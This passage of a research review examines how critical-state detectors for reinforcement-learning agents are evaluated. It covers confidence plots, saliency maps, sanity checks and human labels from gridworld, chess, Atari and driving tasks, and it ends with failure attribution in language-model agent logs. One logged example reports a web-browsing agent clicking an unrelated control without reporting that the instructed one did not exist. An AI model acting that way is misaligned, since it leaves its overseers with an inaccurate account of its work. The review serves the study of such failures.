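It is also unclear how stable these differences are. The means are percentages, but the standard deviations look like fractions of 1. If they were percentage points, some averages would vary by only about a tenth of a point between seeds, which is hard to believe for separately trained networks. If they are fractions, 0.12 means 12 points, and the gap between ordinary steps and doors opened without the key is only about one standard deviation. The 34-point gap for the locked door is reliable under either interpretation.

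The table leaves out the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues count a step as ordinary only if the agent is more than two squares from any place where it could open a door or pick up the key. The table has no row for closer steps that aren't immediately before or after one of these actions. A detector that reacts slightly too early or too late would raise its false alarms on those steps.

The averages don't provide a threshold either. Elsewhere in the supplement, Liu and colleagues describe scores of 0.73, 0.92 and 0.94 as high and 0.6 as low, while the average score for opening a door without the key is 0.67. If scores really shift by 12 points between training runs, a cut-off that suits one run could misclassify many steps in another.

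The scores are also not calibrated probabilities. If they were, their average would equal the share of steps that are critical. Every type of step in the table has an average score of about 0.5 or more, so roughly half or more of the steps would have to be critical, but the labelling rule as written implies about a third.

Average scores are a poor guide to a single step in a single episode. The supplement gives the variance of the LSTM detector's scores as 0.12, but the averages in the table range only from 0.50 to 0.88, which can account for a variance of at most 0.036. Most of the variation is therefore probably between steps of the same type, although steps missing from the table and padding at the ends of episodes may contribute. Many episodes could contain an ordinary step that scores higher than the key.

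Even the ordering of the scores is weaker support than it seems, because the opposite ordering would have been just as easy to explain. Liu and colleagues reason that opening a door without the key matters less because the agent cannot finish without the key. But one could equally argue that it matters more, because the agent has to open a door to reach the key. Once it has the key, it needs only the locked door, and opening another ordinary door would usually be a detour.

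### Highlighted frames in Pong and Connect 4

Atari games usually have no marked steps to shade, so researchers show the highest-scoring frames and discuss whether they make sense. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this in *EDGE* for a detector that learns to predict an episode's final reward. In a won episode of Pong, the top frames are those where the agent hits the ball. Guo and colleagues infer that the agent won by sending a difficult ball into a corner the opponent could barely reach. In a lost episode, the top frames are the last few, where the agent misses, and Guo and colleagues infer that it was caught out of position. In another game, a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker, and they describe the highlights as "matching human perceptions".

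*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that learns at which steps an agent could act at random without changing its total reward. In Pong, it ranks frames as most important when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and least important when the ball is flying toward the opponent. Cheng and colleagues write that this matches human intuition, since an agent that acts badly as the ball approaches will miss it.

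Both groups count agreement with intuition as support, but quite different highlights can seem intuitive. The approach, the hit and the miss all look important once someone has pointed them out. Yet by the definitions based on Q-values, the end of a miss, when the ball is already past the paddle, is not critical.

The scores also don't fully support the interpretations. A high score on the frame where the agent hits the ball is equally consistent with a clever shot into the corner and a routine return followed by an opponent's blunder.

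One advantage of the StateMask picture is that Cheng and colleagues explain early in their paper, while motivating the design, why the frames just before contact should matter and those just after a launch should not. However, a rule that flags every frame in which the ball moves toward the agent would produce almost the same picture without any information about the agent.

In Connect 4, two players drop stones into a grid and try to line up four. In Cheng and colleagues' example, StateMask highlights the winner's first move and last two moves. They cite an analysis of the game which found that starting in the centre column typically brings an advantage. This is better support than intuition because the analysis didn't depend on StateMask. But it concerns which opening move is best, and doesn't establish that the opening matters more than the moves in the middle of the game.

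Work on features also appeals to intuition. In *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a heat map for a pole-balancing agent gives the most weight to the pole's angle, and the paper defends the map by saying that this "aligns with physical intuition".

### Testing the stories people tell about saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. These maps highlight the important parts of a single frame. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the papers treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

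Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The researcher can then change the game and check whether the map responds as the claim implies. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the researcher move objects and then redraws the screen correctly. They tested three claims:

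- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it depended on the location and not just on the tunnel.
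- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score is often as salient as the player's own character, which suggests that the agent uses the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The reward changed by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274.
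- Enemies in Amidar seem to become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, this was clearly visible for only one of the five enemies, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer and further away themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028.

They conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their three cases show that plausible readings can be wrong, but not how often this happens, because they chose the behaviours for being atypical, interesting or popular. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object that testing the claims still relied on inspecting the maps by hand.

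*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) gives a similar example with robot arms, comparing two agents faced with a distracting object. One agent's map highlighted the distractor strongly and the other's hardly at all, yet both agents lost more than 70% of their performance.

### How much of the critique applies to step scores

The criticism of how people interpret saliency maps applies almost entirely to highlighted frames too. A highlighted frame contains the ball, both paddles and the score, and the viewer decides which of them made the frame important. Guo and colleagues' account of the ball in the corner is the kind of claim that Atrey and colleagues found in the saliency literature. Atrey and colleagues' survey didn't cover step scores, though, so it doesn't show how often researchers leave such claims about step scores untested.

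Their technical criticism applies only to some detectors. Saliency methods blur or cover pixels, producing pictures the game could never generate, and a network's response to such pictures may mean little. The Deep State Identifier has the same problem because it dims whole frames. StateMask changes the agent's actions instead, and the game continues under its own rules.

Step scores are also easier to refute than claims such as "the agent is focusing on the tunnel," which have no direct test. If a score implies that the agent's action at step 40 matters for the result, a researcher can change that action and play on to check.

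Atrey and colleagues' method would transfer well to the gridworld. A researcher could move the key to another room, or add a second key that opens nothing. If the detector has learned what matters for success, its confidence peak should move with the useful key, and the useless key should not produce a peak.

### Randomising the model or the data

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned.

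Guided backpropagation, a widely used method, failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. With another method, integrated gradients, a bird remained recognisable in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye would have accepted the map even though its signed values had lost almost all correlation with the original.

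Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 states from each. They point out that the test identifies methods that don't work at all but doesn't measure how good the others are. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one of them determines the label.

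Guo and colleagues chose the saliency methods they compared with EDGE partly because those methods had passed such checks. Liu and colleagues report neither test for the Deep State Identifier, but both could be adapted to it:

- To randomise the data, a researcher would shuffle "success" and "failure" among the 2,000 training episodes, retrain both networks and redraw the plot. If the line still peaked at doors and keys, the peaks would come from how these events look and not from their connection with success. This is a real possibility, because opening a door suddenly reveals a room and picking up a key makes an object disappear.
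- To randomise the model, it wouldn't be enough to scramble the return predictor after training, because the finished detector runs without it. The researcher would have to train a new detector against a predictor with random weights. Peaks at the same events would mean that the predictor's knowledge of success and failure had not produced them.

A researcher could also replace the agent with an untrained one and compare the scores at the same states. The expected result depends on the detector's purpose. Guo and colleagues present different highlights for two policies in the runner game as evidence that EDGE's explanations depend on the policy, while Liu and colleagues want the Deep State Identifier to work for any policy in a given environment. Unchanged scores would therefore be a failure for EDGE but a success for the Deep State Identifier, so researchers need to say beforehand which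 result they expect.

### A plot with a reference curve

A more recent plot compares a detector with an exact answer. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The agent, a language model, can move left or right, pick up the key, or unlock the door.

The method, RICL, asks a language model to read what happened after a given step and write advice for the agent. The agent then reconsiders the same state with the advice in its prompt. RICL combines the results from several episodes into an improved policy π′, and scores each state by how far π′ differs from the original policy π₀:

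score(s) = KL(π′(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies choose every action with the same probability. By this definition, a state is critical if the agent's behaviour there needs to change, so a state the agent already handles perfectly scores zero.

The corridor is small enough to calculate what the improved policy should be. If the matrix P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π₀, and R contains the rewards, the value of every state is

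V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The appendix prints this formula with the signs reversed, presumably by mistake. The reference policy multiplies the original probability of each action by exp(A/β), where β controls the size of the change, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reference curve shows this policy's divergence from π₀.

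The reference curve peaks twice, first at a state where an expert would head for the key but this agent often doesn't, and again when the agent picks up the key. RICL's curve peaks at both states. The plot also includes a method that asks a language model which state in an episode was critical. Over 1,000 episodes, this method identified the key pickup but missed the earlier state.

Human labels would probably have favoured the wrong detector here. Someone who labelled the corridor the way Liu and colleagues labelled their gridworld would mark the key and the door. The rival would be scored as correct at the key, and RICL's earlier peak would be scored as a false alarm, even though that peak reveals a weakness of this particular agent. The reference curve has no major peak at the door, presumably because the agent reliably unlocks it once it has the key.

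The comparison has limits. The curves are normalised, so their heights are not directly comparable, and the text describes their agreement without measuring it. The reference also uses RICL's own definition of a critical state, so agreement can show that RICL estimates criticality well under that definition, but not that the definition is right. The comparison also covers only one tiny task, in which the exact answer can be computed.

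### Making pictures testable

Confidence plots and highlighted frames are still useful because they take almost no effort to make and reveal gross failures faster than a table of scores does. In the plot for the detector without the reverse loss, for example, you can see at a glance that the confidence line never rises.

Researchers can also use pictures to form hypotheses. Shen and colleagues noticed in a single example of a language-model agent searching the web that searching, reading and answering seemed to contribute differently. They then measured how much the choice of action mattered in hundreds of states. Guo and colleagues saw that in episodes the runner lost, the scores were highest at the steps where the blocker deliberately fell over. They guessed that seeing this distracted the runner, and when they tested this by hiding the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner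 won more often.

Pictures would be much better evidence if researchers fixed their predictions before running the detector. If someone names five steps of a 32-step episode in advance, the probability that they match the five highest-scoring steps by luck is 1 in 201,376. Liu and colleagues come close to this in another gridworld experiment, where they already knew how two policies differed: one always enters a wrong room after fetching the key. They train the detector to tell the policies apart, and the highest scores fall inside that room.

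Explanations that people give after seeing a method's choices are much weaker evidence. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), which covers 500 questions, people judge which steps are critical relative to what the model can currently do. This standard is sensible because criticality depends on the agent, but people see the method's chosen steps while judging, so they can easily find reasons to justify those choices.

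The choice of episodes matters too. If a detector ranks the key first in only one episode in ten, a researcher who looks at 20 episodes still has an 88% chance of finding at least one that makes a good figure. Choosing episodes at random and including failures as well as successes would remove this advantage. Huber and colleagues let an algorithm pick their example frame to prevent cherry-picking.

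Another remedy is to plot a simpler rival detector's scores for the same episode, because luck is rarely the most serious alternative explanation. In the gridworld, a good rival would score each step by how much the image changes from the previous frame. In Pong, it would flag every frame in which the ball is moving toward the agent. If these rules produce the same peaks, the plot is not evidence for the more complicated method.

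With a reference curve, the researcher can also measure the match instead of judging it by eye. *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (2026) does this for image generation, where a model removes noise from a picture in 16 steps. Over 511 runs, the estimated importance of the steps had a rank correlation of 0.838 with the measured improvement in reward, and the two peaks were 0.74 steps apart on average, compared with 5.3 for peaks placed at random. However, if the true peak nearly always falls at the same step, always choosing that step would also score well, so the comparison needs to include that baseline.

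## Human labels in driving, chess and Atari, and what they measure

Liu and colleagues considered hand labelling impractical in general and labelled only a gridworld. A few other groups have collected human reference data for larger tasks. Of the data described below, only the driving labels mark whole states, as the gridworld labels do. The chess and Atari data mark parts of a state, so they serve as a reference for feature-level explanations.

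| Task | Who provided the reference | What they marked | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | People, number not reported | Whole states, as dangerous or not | Not reported | No detector scored directly |
| Chess | Three experts | Important pieces | 100 puzzles | AUC 0.92 |
| Six Atari games | Expert players, through a network that predicts their gaze | Areas of the screen | 100 images per game | Correlation 0.320 |

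### Dangerous states on a simulated highway

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, look for crashes of a self-driving policy in simulation. A search program controls the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and tries to cause a collision. Crashes are most informative when the tested car drives badly beforehand. To steer the search towards such crashes, the researchers trained a neural network on human labels of whether states from simulated drives were dangerous. The search then earned extra reward for passing through states the network rated as dangerous.

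Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the crashes by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe states was 32% with the human labels, compared with 21% for a search guided only by the distance to the car ahead. They also tried Huang and colleagues' measure, the best Q-value minus the average, which improved only slightly on the distance-only search.

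The labels therefore helped the search, but they probably don't measure criticality in the sense of how much the agent's action matters. Du and Driggs-Campbell give two examples in which danger and the Q-value measure of criticality differ. In the first, a car has others ahead of it and on both sides, all at a safe distance. Changing lane or accelerating would cause a crash, so the measure is high, but nothing dangerous is happening. In the second, the car is about to have an unavoidable collision. All actions are equally bad, so the measure is close to zero, but the state is clearly dangerous.

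Suppose an action is worth 1 if it avoids a crash and 0 otherwise, and two of the five actions are safe for the boxed-in car. The measure gives this state 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the doomed state 0, but the doomed state ranks higher by the labels. A danger label is closer to a judgement that the expected return is low, whatever the agent does next, so a detector that correctly identifies critical states could score badly against such labels.

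The title credits "domain experts", but the paper doesn't describe the labellers or report how often they agreed. Some researchers who label the logs of language-model agents do report agreement.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that explains its decisions. Its annotators first mark the critical components of a scene from the two seconds before a decision. They then label the decision and write an explanation that may cite only those components, which prevents them from citing evidence that appeared afterwards. The same precaution would be useful for labelling critical states, because someone who knows how an episode ended can easily let the outcome influence how they label earlier steps.

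### Important pieces in chess puzzles

In *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), three chess players with Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A majority vote settled disagreements. Each puzzle has a single correct move, so the labellers had a much clearer question to answer than "which moments were important?"

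Puri and colleagues used the labels to test SARFA, a method that removes one piece at a time and has the chess engine evaluate the position again. It converts the Q-values of the moves into probabilities and calculates two numbers. Δp is how much the probability of the chosen move falls when the piece disappears. K is 1/(1 + D), where D is the KL divergence between the probabilities of the other moves with and without the piece. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

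score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A piece scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen move worse relative to the others and hardly changes how the others compare with each other. For example, a queen scores low if removing it makes every move worse by the same amount.

SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning it scored an important piece above an unimportant one in about 92% of pairings. It did better than two earlier methods, including one from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however many pieces the experts mark, so this result is easier to interpret than the gridworld F1 score. The harmonic mean also did better than five alternatives, including Δp alone and K alone. That comparison used the same 100 puzzles, so if it decided the formula, 0.92 is slightly too high.

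The AUC also depends on whether empty squares count as unimportant items. The paper's wording suggests they don't. Counting them would make the task much easier. In a position with 5 important pieces, 15 unimportant ones and 44 empty squares that always score lowest, an AUC of 0.92 over the whole board would correspond to an AUC of only 0.69 over the pieces alone.

The engine was Stockfish, which chooses moves by searching ahead and did not learn to play by reinforcement learning. It is strong enough that it probably finds the correct move in most puzzles, and for the same reasons as the experts. Agreement with experts is better evidence about an agent like this than about one that might have learned to win in an odd way.

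### Where people look in Atari games

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares agents with people in six Atari games. The human data come from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), which recorded players' eye movements and actions. The players advanced the game almost frame by frame, so they had time to look at whatever they needed.

Agents make many mistakes that experts don't, so they reach states for which no gaze recordings exist. Guo, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict human gaze and used its predictions as the reference. On recordings it had not seen, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. To find out which parts of the screen an agent used, they blurred one small area at a time and measured how the agent's network responded.

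The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Untrained networks therefore already showed more than half of the final agreement, probably because they responded to conspicuous shapes. Agents trained from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.924 with each other, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the low agreement with people. Errors in the predicted gaze may explain some of that low agreement.

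Agents whose maps were more human-like tended to play better. During training, similarity to human gaze and game score had an average correlation of 0.813. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training are correlated. Comparing different algorithms avoids that problem, and the average correlation over five games was still 0.631.

An agent can attend to the same parts of the screen as people do and still lose. Guo, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention maps were closer to human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, the agent attended to the ghost, as a person would, and then ran into it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than in ordinary play, and in one frame the agent did not attend to an enemy.

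Gaze is also an incomplete record of what matters to people. A player can remember how many lives are left without looking at the counter. Guo, Zhang and colleagues therefore regard being looked at as sufficient but not necessary for something to be important, and add a measure that penalises agents only for neglecting what people look at:

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P)

Q is the human map and P is the agent's, and areas where Q is zero add nothing to the sum. The choice of measure matters because agents attend to more of the screen than people do, and some of the extra areas are relevant. Breakout agents with a discount factor of 0.9999, which gives distant rewards nearly full weight, focused on the number of lives, which people rarely look at. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 focused mainly on the ball.

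### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Human labels record what matters to a person who understands the task, but an agent may depend on something else even when its explanation agrees with those labels. In Pong, heat maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, roughly as a person would expect. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent whose decisions can be read as a decision tree, and found that it compared its own paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. In frames from random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a 0.996 correlation.

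Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Ordinary deep agents trained on the normal game fell to the level of random play. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might use the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position.

The shortcut is the more likely explanation, although hiding the opponent produces a picture the agent has never seen, and this alone could make even an agent that follows the ball play worse. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents also do worse when the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

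Suppose the labels for Pong mark the ball and the agent's own paddle, and a detector correctly reports that the agent relies on the two paddles. The detector matches one label but misses the ball, so its precision, recall and F1 score are all 50%. A detector that ignored the agent and named the objects people expect would score 100%.

The problem occurs in many Atari games besides Pong. Blüml and colleagues had people practise one of 15 Atari games and then play an altered version, usually an easier one, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars have stopped. Human scores rose in 13 of the games. Even the most robust standard deep agent lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. The researchers chose alterations that gave most agents trouble, so the results don't show how often agents rely on shortcuts.

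What a low score against human labels means depends on how the labels relate to the agent:

| Labels and agent | What a low score means for a detector |
|---|---|
| The agent uses what people mark | The detector is wrong about the agent. |
| The agent uses a cue people ignore | The detector may have correctly found the agent's cue. |
| The agent ignores a cue people use | The detector may have correctly left out something the agent doesn't use. |
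| Both miss something that affects the outcome | The detector may have found a real influence on the outcome, but it is wrong if it presents this as something the agent uses. |

A low score is clear evidence against the detector only in the top row. The Pong shortcut belongs in the second row, as does the Amidar agent, which often died early when Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed game score.

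The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, may be an example of the third row. As the ball approached, the agent's heat map highlighted little besides its own paddle. The paper suggests that the ball and the opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needed to watch them. The only evidence is a heat map, and the paper reports no test in which the ball moved unexpectedly. If the map is right, a detector that left out the ball would be faithful to the agent but score worse against human labels. Ignoring the ball could also be a dangerous blind spot, as ignoring the enemy appears to have been for the agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

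An example for the bottom row is a patch of ice that looks like wet road to both the labellers and a self-driving car. Neither would treat it as important until the car skids. The chess labels have a similar gap. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that an empty square can be essential to a move, but SARFA only removes pieces and the experts marked only pieces, so a detector could agree with the experts perfectly and still miss every important empty square.

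A researcher can't tell from the score alone which row applies, and has to change the game and see how the agent responds, as Delfosse and colleagues did by hiding the opponent.

### When labels can be right whatever the agent does

These examples mostly concern cues, which are parts of a state. A label of a whole state can still be correct when the agent relies on an unexpected cue. For example, a Pong agent that relies on the position of the opponent's paddle still has to move its own paddle in time to meet the ball. Someone who marks the ball's approach as critical could therefore be right about the moment even if they are wrong about which cue the agent uses.

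A label can describe what matters for the outcome without indicating what the agent attends to. Spielberg and Azaria suggest thinking of criticality as proportional to the variance of the optimal Q-values across the available actions. These values assume perfect play after the action, so they don't depend on the agent.

In Spielberg and Azaria's Shooter game, a gun has one bullet to fire at a moving target, and the episode ends with a reward of +1 for a hit or −1 for a miss. They give every state before the shot a criticality of 1 and every state after it 0. The zeros are right for any agent, because no action has any effect once the bullet is in the air, so all actions in a given state have the same Q-value under every policy.

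Labels of 1, which mark a state as critical, are less reliable. Suppose every immediate shot would miss but a later one could hit. With perfect play, waiting is worth +1 and each of the three shots is worth −1, so the choice is critical. If the agent will miss later anyway, waiting is also worth −1, and its choice makes no difference. The label is then correct about the task but not about what this agent stands to gain or lose.

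The reply therefore holds when labels mark whole states by their effect on the outcome, the labellers understand the task well enough to judge that effect, and the detector is meant to find states that matter in the task. If the detector is meant to find the states that determine a particular agent's return, the agent must also play competently. The gridworld labels come fairly close to meeting these conditions, though they mark subgoals, which differ slightly from critical choices. The driving labels and gaze data don't meet them, because the former record danger and the latter record where people look. The chess labels mark pieces rather than states, but they can be right about the position no matter which engine is playing, and a researcher can test them by removing a marked piece and checking whether the move still works.

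The reply doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust a particular agent. The passenger in Huang and colleagues' hypothetical car, for example, needs to know about the car's mistake at empty crosswalks, even though correct labels leave it out.

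## Human labels of the decisive error in language-model agent logs

Since 2025, the largest sets of human-labelled steps have come from language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages, searching the web and running code. Developers train many of the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning. The episodes are text logs, which are much easier to label than games because they usually include the agent's reasons for each action. The logs are also fairly short, with averages between about 9 and 120 steps in the human-labelled sets in this section, compared with about 2,650 for an episode of Seaquest. A program can check the outcome of most of the tasks, so the labellers know before they start which runs failed.

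*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A customer asks an airline's agent to change two flights and upgrade them to business class if $200 will cover it. Upgrading both would cost $408. At step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires every flight in a reservation to be in the same cabin. The payments fail, and the agent tries one payment method after another before passing the customer to a human. The annotators marked step 25 as the cause of the failure, although the agent had already left an insurance fee out of its calculations at step 13 and made several more mistakes after step 25.

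### One mistake in a failed run

Step 25 is the decisive error step, the earliest step at which correcting the agent's mistake would have turned the failure into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, write this as

t* = min { t : Z(τ̃_t) = 1 }

Here τ̃_t is the run that results if someone keeps everything before step t, corrects the action at step t and lets the system continue. Z is 1 if that run succeeds.

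A critical state is one where the choice of action matters, whether or not the agent chooses well. In Pong, every approach of the ball may be critical, but only an approach the agent misjudges can contain a decisive error. Successful runs have many critical states and no decisive error. If three of the four available actions would succeed and the agent picks the fourth, it may lose the episode through a decisive error in a state that is not critical when measured by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values.

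These labels are therefore a poor reference for evaluating a detector of critical states. If a detector correctly flagged ten critical states in a failed run, including the one with the decisive error, its precision measured against these labels would be 10%. The labels are better suited to evaluating failure attribution methods, which try to find the decisive error.

Which error counts as decisive also depends on what is assumed to happen after the correction. Suppose an agent books the wrong date at step 5 and the wrong airport at step 9, and would get the airport wrong whatever the date. Jin and colleagues let the system continue after the correction, so correcting either mistake alone leaves the other in place, and the run has no decisive error. Qi and colleagues assume that the rest of the run goes correctly after the correction, which makes step 5 decisive. Read literally, their definition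 would also include an early mistake that the agent later repaired, because correcting it and doing everything else right would lead to success. A separate rule in their instructions to annotators excludes such mistakes.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts every step with an uncorrected error that contributed to the failure, instead of requiring a single step. Both bookings would therefore qualify.

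### Who&When

Much of the later work uses Who&When, a 2025 set of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles work on the same task. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the logs come from CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One. CaptainAgent assembles a team of agents automatically. In Magentic-One, an agent called the Orchestrator gives instructions to others, such as the web-browsing WebSurfer. Researchers call the CaptainAgent logs "algorithm-generated" and the Magentic-One logs "hand-crafted". They average 8.7 and 51.6 steps, respectively.

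Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DoVer* that the labels came from several annotators, who read the logs independently and then settled their differences by discussion. The annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of their annotations and initially disagreed on about 20%.

The annotation guidelines, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, differ slightly from the definition. Under them, the annotator first chooses the responsible agent, then the first step at which that agent made a mistake. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator picks the one whose mistake was most serious. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the annotator must still choose one. Suppose one agent's small mistake at step 3 and another's serious mistake at step 10 both proved fatal, and correcting the first would have prevented the second. The decisive error is at step 3 under the definition, but an annotator following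 the guidelines would probably choose step 10. The annotators also had to judge by reading whether a correction would have saved the run. They couldn't rerun it, because the published logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved state needed for a replay.

Researchers score predictions on these logs in three ways. Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. Step accuracy with tolerance also accepts a prediction within a set number of steps of the label. This last score is informative only if the tolerance is small, because allowing five steps either way accepts up to 11 steps, or about a fifth of an average hand-crafted log.

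In the original results that Ma and colleagues list, a model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in about 55% of cases, but the right step in only 5.3% of the hand-crafted logs and 12.5% of the algorithm-generated ones. The 12.5% is lower than the scores for random guessing, which is right about 19% of the time, and for always choosing the first step, which Jin and colleagues find is right 16% of the time.

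### A second look at the labels and the prompts

Ma and colleagues found that much of this failure had little to do with diagnosis. The original prompt did not number the steps, so the model had to count them, and it named a step beyond the end of the log in 13.8% of the hand-crafted logs and 20.6% of the algorithm-generated ones. Ma and colleagues first numbered the steps, then also added a summary of the annotators' guidelines, which the original prompt had left out.

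| Prompt and model | Step accuracy, hand-crafted (%) | Step accuracy, algorithm-generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Original prompt, GPT-4o | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Numbered steps, GPT-4o | 20.7 | 40.5 |
| Numbered steps and guidelines, GPT-4o | 23.6 | 35.5 |
| Numbered steps and guidelines, GPT-5 | 23.6 | 45.8 |

Nearly all the improvement came from numbering the steps. The table gives little support for Ma and colleagues' claim that the guidelines improved performance further. The three-point gain on the hand-crafted logs is within the variation between repeated runs, and accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell by five points. Their description of step accuracy as "only around 20%, even with the latest GPT-5 model" is true only of the hand-crafted logs. GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on the algorithm-generated logs.

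They then reviewed the labels of the 29 hand-crafted logs that come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, and judged 14 of them doubtful. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was to blame. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

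One log shows the first two problems together. The agents tried four times to find a piece of information on a website. The label is at step 32, in the first attempt, where WebSurfer failed to scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. In the second attempt, the agents tried a calendar instead. The Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. The final attempt ended when a content filter blocked a call to the language model. Allowing a small tolerance around the label wouldn't help with a log like this, because the defensible answers are more than 20 steps apart.

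The same filter ended the runs in at least five other logs that the reviewers examined. In one, the label is at step 4, where the reviewers saw no obvious error, but the filter did not stop the run until step 24. It is hard to see how an annotator could have known that a different action at step 4 would have led to success.

On the 15 logs whose labels Ma and colleagues considered sound, GPT-5 was right 53% of the time, compared with 7% on the 14 doubtful ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 24%. The groups are small, and Ma and colleagues found the doubtful labels while comparing the models' answers with the existing ones. If they examined a label more closely because a model disagreed with it, the review itself produced part of the gap. They call their result consistent with the 15–30% uncertainty the original annotators reported, but they doubted 14 of the 29 labels, or 48%. The 29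 logs are longer than most in the set, so they may be harder to label.

Ma and colleagues' own method, DoVer, tests a suspected error by executing the correction. It edits the Orchestrator's plan or instruction at the suspected step, keeps everything before it, and runs the system from there three times. A hypothesis is validated if at least two runs succeed, and refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little progress. The team had to collect new failures on the same tasks, so the results don't directly confirm or refute the Who&When labels. Of 99 edits on the GAIA tasks, 16 validated the hypothesis, 5 partly validated it, 21 refuted it and 57 were inconclusive.

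Many of the inconclusive cases arose because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. In one, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen. The definition of a decisive error assumes that a correct action is available. If the agent has no tool for that action, the missing tool is arguably the cause of the failure, rather than any particular step. Even the validated cases need a control, since a system that behaves randomly may succeed on a second try without any edit. Rerunning it from the same step with the original instruction would show how often this happens.

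### Step accuracy in 2026

Newer models do better on Who&When but still miss most of the labelled steps in the hand-crafted logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models released that year. Jin and colleagues trained a detector, ReCast, on a separate set of labelled logs. Qi and colleagues' TrajDebug is a multi-stage prompting method that lists an agent's errors, checks which ones the agent repaired, then selects one.

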